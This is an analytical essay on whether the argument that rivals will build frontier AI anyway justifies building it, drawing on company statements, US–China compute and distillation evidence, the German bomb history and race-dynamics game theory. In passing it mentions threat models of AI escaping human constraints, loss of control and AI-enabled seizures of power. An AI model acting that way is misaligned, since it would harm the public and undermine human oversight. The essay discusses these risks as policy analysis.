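# Does "If We Don't, Someone Else Will" Justify Building Frontier AI? The Argument and the Comparison with Biological Weapons Bans

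## What does "if we don't, someone else will" claim, and who says it?

The inevitability argument is that because others will build a technology anyway, building it oneself is permissible, or even better than abstaining. Several of the people who run the leading AI companies have warned that AI could end in catastrophe, and this argument is a large part of their answer to why they keep building it.

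Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the few companies that build them. The gravest warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Many warnings also concern race dynamics, the pressure on each developer or state to go faster and take less care because rivals might win. Critics say the inevitability argument intensifies the race, while its proponents cite the race as proof that nobody else is going to stop.

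Critics also compare AI with two kinds of weapons that governments agreed to give up. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspection system. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has inspectors who check that members comply.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs:

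1. Someone else will build it.
2. Our abstaining would change little.
3. It is better, or no worse, that we build it.

So we may build it, or even should.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. A rival may get there only years later, in which case abstaining would delay the technology by years, or may be hurrying mainly because we are. The argument also depends heavily on what "it" means. We can predict much more confidently that somebody will release a slightly better model next spring than that somebody will build superintelligence.

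Premise 3 contains an "or", and each half supports a different argument. If our building the thing is merely no worse than a rival's building it, we have an excuse, because our choice makes no difference and so nobody can blame us for it. This excuse shows only that we may build, since making no difference is not a reason to do anything. The most reckless builder can use it as well as the most careful, and two rivals can both use it without contradiction. "We are the safer builder" is a claim of benefit, so it can also support the conclusion that we should build. But it needs evidence about how the builder behaves compared with its rivals, and it cannot be true of two rivals at once.

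The claim of benefit is also in tension with premise 2, because if our staying out would change little, it is unclear how our going in could do much good. Anyone who holds both has to say that abstaining would barely affect whether and when the technology arrives, while taking part would affect how it arrives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues roughly this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that with a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, the "how" matters enormously, because whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

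Premise 3 also assumes that a new AI company would replace a rival, but new companies usually build alongside their rivals. The fair comparison is therefore between a world with the existing rivals and one with those rivals plus the newcomer. To justify entering, a safety-minded newcomer has to improve the outcome in some specific way, such as producing research that others adopt or setting standards that others feel obliged to match, and that improvement has to outweigh the effect of any speed the extra competition adds.

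### The employee, the company and the state

The "we" in the argument may be a person, a firm or a government, and the premises mean something different for each.

For an employee, "someone else" is the next applicant. One engineer's departure rarely stops a project, so premise 2 looks strong, though it is weaker for the few people a company could not soon replace. Amodei recalls that after he joined the field in 2014, as the risks became clearer to him, he had to ask whether he should work in it at all. Part of his answer was that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build the systems.

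Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, came to the opposite decision and resigned in September 2026. He told reporters that developers were building a human-level or superhuman mind without understanding what it wants, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He did not deny that rivals matter, and he urged the United States and China to slow down together, warning that otherwise they would run the same race against each other. So a person can accept that others will keep building and still decline to take part. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that Coxon and Amodei, who published his own diagnosis that same month, described the same dangers and disagreed only about what to do, since Anthropic would not commit to slowing down alone.

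When a company makes this argument, "someone else" is another company, often in the same country and under the same law. That matters for premise 1 because a single government could in principle bind all the firms under its law at once. A company also has investors and customers, which give it a motive unrelated to safety for finding the argument persuasive.

States have no government above them, and their "someone else" is a rival power. Most people allow a state to put its own security first in a way they would not allow a firm to put its profits first. But a state can also do things that an engineer or a company cannot, such as negotiate a treaty or restrict what its rival can buy.

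### How the companies put it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints their exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed to him that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top fifty or so people, let the technology belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, pay the staff as a start-up would if it worked, and support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI opened that December.

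In his short email, Altman moves from whether humanity can stop AI to whether one more group should start building it, but these are separate questions. Even if nobody can prevent AI for good, a founder can't conclude much from that about how soon it would come without him. Altman also gives no reason for preferring almost anyone else to Google.

Some of that reason surfaced in September 2017, when his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman about who should control the company. They recalled that OpenAI's goal was to avoid a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across cognitive work. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind could create such a dictatorship. But they told Musk that the structure under negotiation could end with him in absolute control. They also asked Altman whether AGI was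 truly his main motivation. So two years after the first email, the people inside the project did not agree that their own side could be trusted with AGI.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes a case with more parts. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) bases the argument chiefly on the needs of safety research. According to Anthropic, many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic concludes that an organisation that cares about safety has to have frontier models of its own.

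This argument also depends on premise 1, because there would be far less need to study such systems by building them if nobody else were going to build them. The company conceded that research done for the sake of safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it might prefer progress slow enough to spread the change over centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than the ones it hoped for. It also said that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, and that it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but put off public deployment until the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. The delay applies premise 2 to a single product, since a release changes less once others have released something similar.

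The shorter version appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls its own position peculiar because it thinks AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history, yet develops it anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the ground to developers who care less about safety. This is the claim of benefit, not the excuse. It is also conditional. In 2023 the company had allowed for a pessimistic case in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In that case, it wrote, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and it would instead have to sound the alarm. By Anthropic's own account, being more careful than other developers would not always justify building advanced AI.

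People disagree about whether Anthropic has kept to the bet. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes one critic's charge that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of capability, then released models that did. The critic advises employees and potential recruits to treat Anthropic as an ordinary competitor in the race. If the critic is right, the claim of benefit becomes closer to the excuse.

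Amodei gave the argument its fullest form in an essay of January 2026. The day after it came out, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Its subject is "powerful AI", by which Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Near the end, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea of stopping this technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". His reasoning goes in steps:

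- The recipe is simple. Powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation, and has probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor, if not before.
- So no single company can hold it back: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."
- Suppose all the companies in democratic countries stopped, whether by mutual agreement or because regulators made them. Authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".
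- Nobody could talk those countries out of it, because the economic and military value is enormous and no meaningful means of enforcement exists.

The opening steps are about technology and commerce, and bear on what a company should do. The rest is a political forecast. The argument depends mostly on this forecast, which extends the claim from "one firm cannot stop this" to "nobody can". The forecast is also the part that human decisions could most readily change. An enforcement mechanism that does not exist in January may exist later if governments build one. Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," arguing that new technologies follow the money and that regulation changes where the money is.

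Amodei's own remedy weakens the claim. He wants democracies to deny autocracies the chips and chipmaking equipment that powerful AI requires. Delaying autocracies by a few years would give democracies time to build more carefully and still finish first, with common rules to govern the race among their own companies. The plan can work only if the recipe for powerful AI is not quite so simple, because one ingredient, chips, is scarce and a few countries control it. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even this much, and says the trap is that AI is "such a glittering prize" that a civilisation finds it very hard to restrain at all.

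By September he was calling for the industry to slow down, but he had not dropped the older reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He describes Anthropic's middle way as a "race to the top", in which a company that builds carefully and still prospers forces its rivals to compete on safety. This is at least a specific way that one more competitor could do good.

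### How the state puts it

The American government makes a blunter case. The White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins".

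In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the reasoning behind such statements before arguing against it. They find four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon; that sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals; that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and that some rival is already racing or is likely to. The last assumption restates premise 1. Premise 2 is almost absent, because a government that thinks this way believes its own abstaining would change nearly everything, and for the worse, whereas a company says its abstaining would change little.

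The two philosophers also distinguish a nation's self-interest from the moral claim that its victory would be much better for the world. Trump's sentence relies only on self-interest, and a Chinese leader could say the same thing just as sensibly. Amodei's case depends on the moral claim because it rests on democracies being safer with such power than autocracies.

Companies and governments can each treat the other as the one that has to act. Amodei asked for coordination among companies and among governments. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied that the easiest way for AI leaders not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes a post in which he added that he would support a company that slowed down out of caution, but that AI leaders should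 "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks was saying that companies were free to stop while the president he advises was insisting that the country must not.

About 25 years ago, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research, which he called "relinquishment." Amodei says Joy's essay affected him deeply, but he thinks the proposal is too pessimistic. Critics answer that people have given up a technology before, and that "if we don't, someone else will" would justify work on biological weapons just as well.

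## Would someone else build it, and how soon?

"Someone else will build it" can mean that the technology will exist eventually, that it will exist soon whatever we do, or that a particular rival will have it first. People often argue for one of these and then rely on another. History and theory give some support to the idea that a useful technology arrives eventually, but they rarely show when. Whether it would arrive soon without us depends on how much other builders rely on our work. Whether a particular rival, now nearly always China, would have it first depends on that country's resources and aims. A company that wants to justify this year's training run has to show at least that the technology would arrive soon anyway, and a government that says it must win has to show that the rival would otherwise get there first.

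### Is the technology bound to arrive?

The usual evidence for inevitability is simultaneous invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, give newer versions of the argument in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). The essay cites Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France, who each worked out the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of the other. It also cites Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Its last example is of societies that developed similar things without any contact. When Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, both sides had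 irrigated farming, currency, street grids and tax officials.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that people discover technology in a fixed order, and that each invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it two years later.

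They also answer the objection that societies have restrained technologies before. Nuclear power was easy to restrain, they say, because coal and gas could do the same job. They think a fair test needs a technology with no substitute, and cite nuclear weapons, the printing press and the encryption software that the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s. They allow that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but think it is too recent, and too slow to bring benefits, to prove much. Their conclusion is weaker than their title suggests. They write that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible", and that only forgoing it entirely seems beyond us, so even on their account a decision to wait could change when the technology arrives.

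Lists of simultaneous discoveries are also weaker evidence than they seem. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed why in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose a thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. The chance that exactly *k* people reach for a given apple is close to e⁻¹/*k*!, so about 368 apples are chosen by no one, 368 by one person, and 264 by two or more. A historian who looked only at those 264 might think every apple was bound to be chosen, even though more than a third were not.

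The missed apples will still be there next season, so the model weakens the claim about timing but not the claim that someone would eventually build powerful AI. More pickers make a miss less likely. With an average of five hands reaching for each apple, the chance that nobody picks a given one falls below 1%. Many well-funded teams are trying to build powerful AI, which suggests that one of them would succeed. But the formula assumes that the pickers cannot see one another, and AI developers watch one another constantly.

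The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the long-run claim more carefully in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls it the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture includes no date, and it is very hard to refute because a defender can say that any missing technology is unimportant, impossible, or merely late. Bostrom thinks the order in which technologies arrive may matter a great deal, and he recommends slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones rather than building everything now.

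Neither argument explains how a society ends up with a technology it would rather not have. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) and called it military–economic adaptationism. Communities choose their tools for many reasons, including religion and taste. But they also compete for wealth and military power, and a community that refuses a tool which brings either one loses ground to neighbours that adopt it. The tool spreads whether that community then copies its neighbours or falls under their influence. People are making real choices up close, but the outcome can look fixed over centuries and whole continents. Dafoe therefore thinks determinists and their critics may each be right, at different scales.

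His mechanism weakens when competition does, so an agreement that lowers the stakes between rivals also lowers the pressure to adopt a tool. The mechanism also requires that the tool benefit whoever adopts it. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would not benefit them, though they might learn this too late. And because this kind of selection is slow, we can't use it to predict whether a rival would have a given AI model in 2027 or in 2032, even if it can explain why every great power ended up with railways.

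Other critics object to treating technology as a force with its own direction. Schneider, in *Shells and peripherals*, quotes the historian Leo Marx, who wrote in 2010 that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen" and that believing otherwise relieves citizens of burdensome decisions. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replied directly to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects total determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first, much as Bostrom recommends. *Water Above the Ocean*, by keller, a more sympathetic reader, accepts that a society's way of producing things predicts much of its character, but finds almost no evidence in Mechanize's essay for its other claim, that the automated world will be a good one. The lack of evidence matters because Barnett and colleagues want to speed the technology up, and inevitability would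 not be a reason to hurry.

It is reasonable to expect that someone will eventually build any technology that offers large and quick advantages, unless people organise to prevent it. But that alone is not a reason to build it this year, which would require evidence about rivals.

### How far behind are the rivals?

The claim that someone else would soon build it is strong when applied to a single American company. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) observes that the leading laboratories swap places on the performance rankings almost monthly. If one of them dropped out, the others would therefore soon fill the gap. This reasoning doesn't cover the case where all of them stop, for which defenders of building point to China.

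The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single index. By that measure, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

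The followers did worse in the autumn. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The lag could grow to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which also reports the scores.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend on the method. Companies release models in jumps, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it in capability, or fit a smooth curve through each country's releases. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers curves because both kinds of matching bias the result. Release dates also understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest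 models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to the lead.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China and the rich democracies layer by layer, from raw materials to apps, and rates them "at parity" in AI models. A buyer choosing a cheap model for customer service might well agree, but someone who fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage can't treat a seven-month gap as parity.

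China's larger weakness is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has one of the country's largest AI data centres, which Huawei filled with its own Ascend chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI's analysts estimated its capacity. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite pictures, worked out how much heat these could remove, inferred the electrical power from that, and then estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 141,000 expected by early 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

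One pair of sites is too little evidence to compare two countries, but broader estimates agree with that comparison. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. China has plenty of electricity but lacks advanced chips and the fast memory that goes into them. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of that memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

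### What a follower's speed can and cannot show

Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the compute, and one reason they are not further behind is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

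American companies say that Chinese companies distill their models on a huge scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese firms. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 180 million messages in five months to five firms. Anthropic competes with these firms and wants Congress to act, so readers might discount its counts. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports separate evidence from Reuters, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents and found that distillation has moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry with Beijing's encouragement. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. Chinese officials defend distillation as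 a standard technique.

Chinese laboratories also depend on American hardware. Nearly a quarter of China's AI compute comes from chips rented in other countries, and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Washington is trying to stop both the rentals and the smuggling. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

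Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, but expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that, according to a person who knows Moonshot's operations, capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. The same person thought that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027. Z.ai, another leading laboratory, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved.

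Other Chinese companies are less exposed to the US curbs. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find new places to rent computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be the critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

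This evidence bears on premise 1. Hall and Héroult are good evidence for inevitability because neither knew of the other's work. If either man had not worked on the aluminium process, the other would still have produced it in 1886. A Chinese laboratory that trains on Claude's answers, using rented Nvidia chips, is not independent in that way. Its arrival seven months after Anthropic shows how fast it can follow, but not when or how it would have got there alone.

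The dependence extends beyond outputs and chips to the choice of what to build. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the founders of DeepSeek were considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept quiet about its methods. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later.

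To work out how long China would take alone, ChinaTalk starts from IFP's estimates. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, the sixteenfold American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and distillation lets Chinese developers close roughly half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that if they could not follow closely behind American developers, they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

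Even that may understate how long they would need if the Americans stopped. In the simplest model, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute lags by the time its compute takes to grow sixteenfold. A lag of 13 months then implies that effective compute, meaning chips plus the gains from better algorithms, grows about thirteenfold a year. Part of that growth comes from ideas that American laboratories discover and others pick up. If growth fell to fourfold a year without those ideas, closing the same gap would take two years. Nobody knows the true figure, but American restraint seems more likely to cause a delay of one to several years than of a few months, and nothing here suggests that the delay would last for generations.

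Copying also makes any lead short-lived. Arbel and Tokson argue that because AI knowledge leaks so easily, a leader that speeds up may speed up its competitors too instead of widening its lead. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI later overtook Google. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the advantage lies in factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. AI models, by contrast, leak through research papers, departing staff, spies and ordinary paid access.

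The companies are trying to stop some of the leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. It argues that such measures, combined with tighter chip controls, could secure the democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. If it is right, American restraint would delay the technology by more than the present gap suggests, because rivals would have lost much of what now helps them keep up.

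Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, might make a small lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and power would still limit how fast AI improves. Their doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, and anyone who thinks a small lead could become decisive has more reason to worry about who is ahead.

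### What is China trying to do?

A rival will get there first only if it has the capacity and is trying. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, examined the idea that China and the United States are racing each other to superintelligence for the advantage it would bring. He found little evidence that the Chinese government had entered such a race, and warned that American talk of one could persuade it to.

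Official Chinese programmes mostly aim to put AI to practical use rather than to build superintelligence. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that the national AI plan of 2017 and the later "AI Plus" initiative aim to work AI into manufacturing, health care, science and public services. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, likewise describes a strategy of winning through wide adoption of cheap, open models. American intelligence agencies say, in an assessment that Just Security quotes, that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. But a government could seek that kind of influence by selling useful AI to much of the world, without wanting superintelligence.

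Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to help them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He treated human-level AI as a certainty and only a starting point. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable early the next year, Z.ai's chief, Tang Jie, answered that it "won't take that long". ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other firms' models. He reportedly argued that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. So at least some people in China want to be first, but it remains doubtful whether the state shares that goal and would pay for it.

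In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Chinese officials are at least reading the same warnings as American officials. The essay is also some evidence against Amodei's forecast that authoritarian countries would never stop, but it doesn't set policy, and a party that fears losing control of AI might either slow down or decide that only the party can be trusted with it.

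### The race as an argument against regulation

American politicians and lobbyists also use the prospect of a Chinese victory to argue against regulating AI. Arbel and Tokson cite Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". They also describe how, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, a trade-group leader called the measure important in the race against China, and advertisements for it warned against letting China get the upper hand. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* cites David Sacks's reasoning that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts".

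Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers a great deal, and racing without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions. As evidence that a lead would not last, he notes that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

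Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, criticizes the same rhetoric from a nearly opposite position. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she says that China is nowhere close to catching up and that Americans keep finding new reasons to fear it will. Some point to China's electricity, though power can't make up for missing chips. Others point to Chinese researchers going home, though of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People in Washington told her they would feel comfortable slowing down once the United States was further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough.

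Abiri says the lead is too fragile to be worth a sacrifice, and Qian says it is too solid to justify panic. They can both be right if China is advancing by copying American work, because it would then stay close behind without catching up. In that case, a pause for safety testing would risk less than Sacks's remark implies, since China would have less to copy for a time.

Fear of China may still be sincere and well founded, since lobbyists repeat true claims as readily as false ones. But people will repeat a claim that saves an industry money whether or not anyone has checked it, and Qian's question about how far ahead is enough suggests that they could keep repeating this one despite almost any evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the claim, because the chip controls and anti-distillation laws it recommends would also hold back its competitors.

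### The German bomb

Governments have misjudged a race before, with enormous consequences. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin. Physicists who had fled Hitler knew how good their former colleagues were, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The German army did start a uranium project that autumn. The fear of a German bomb was sensible given what anyone outside Germany could know.

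By early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the work. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who then gave the research only modest support. That summer the Americans set up the Manhattan Project and began building on an industrial scale. They did not know for more than two years that Germany had stopped seriously pursuing a bomb just as their own effort was expanding. In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission seized papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The last German reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, did not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction.

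Someone who predicted in 1939 that Germany would build the first nuclear weapon was right that such weapons would eventually exist but wrong about the country. The American project also helped the Soviet Union get its own bomb sooner. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed American designs to Moscow, and the bomb that the Soviets tested in August 1949 closely copied the American plutonium weapon. Historians commonly credit espionage with saving them a year or two.

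A government can also make the opposite mistake, as Western governments did when they underestimated the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Rivals do sometimes race, so the German case shows only that the people doing the work need to keep checking their belief about a rival, and to decide in advance what they will do if it turns out to be false.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, later explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he had worked on the bomb for one reason. He had persuaded himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. In March 1944, by his account, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British team at Los Alamos, told him that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Rotblat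 asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. Security officers suspected him of being a spy, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

Almost nobody followed Rotblat in leaving the project. He recalled that some of the colleagues who stayed wanted to see whether the physics would work, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered.

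## Is racing the best choice for a state whose rival may race?

Rotblat left the bomb project when he learned that Germany had given up its own. A government whose rival may still be racing has a harder decision. Many people who favour racing think the decision is easy because they believe racing is better whether the rival races or holds back, which game theorists call a dominant choice. Whether racing is dominant depends mostly on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a defeat. Their reasoning also assumes that the rival will do the same thing whatever the government does.

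### Why racing looks dominant

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning as a payoff table before arguing against it. The figures below are one country's payoffs, and the rival's mirror them. The two philosophers care only about how the numbers rank.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff as advocates of racing see it | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
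| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the advocates' numbers, a country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, because a country that races alone is the only one to get AGI and the power that comes with it. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither raced. This kind of situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

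Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because they think a race brings several separate dangers. Developers might lose control of AI, someone might use obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival might attack, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back. Research on making AI obey would address only the loss of control, and a race would cut that research short. If racing doubled the speed of development, scientists would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next. Racing remains dominant, though, because 1 is still better than the 0 a state gets by holding back while its rival races.

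They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Racing now does no better than holding back when the rival holds back, so they conclude that it is no longer a dominant strategy.

With the final numbers, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if there is any chance that its rival races, so a government that trusted those numbers would still race. Holding back would be the better choice only if racing alone were worth less than 3, which it might be if a catastrophe would be far worse than a rival's victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their numbers. They also take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, because they think no government is ever that certain.

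### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman began the formal study of AI races with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much care to take, knowing that care slows it down. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The danger grows when the teams are more hostile to each other, and usually when there are more of them. It can also grow when they know more about each other's progress, because close rivals then know that taking more care could lose them the race. At maximum hostility, a team in this model considers losing to a rival exactly as bad as a disaster.

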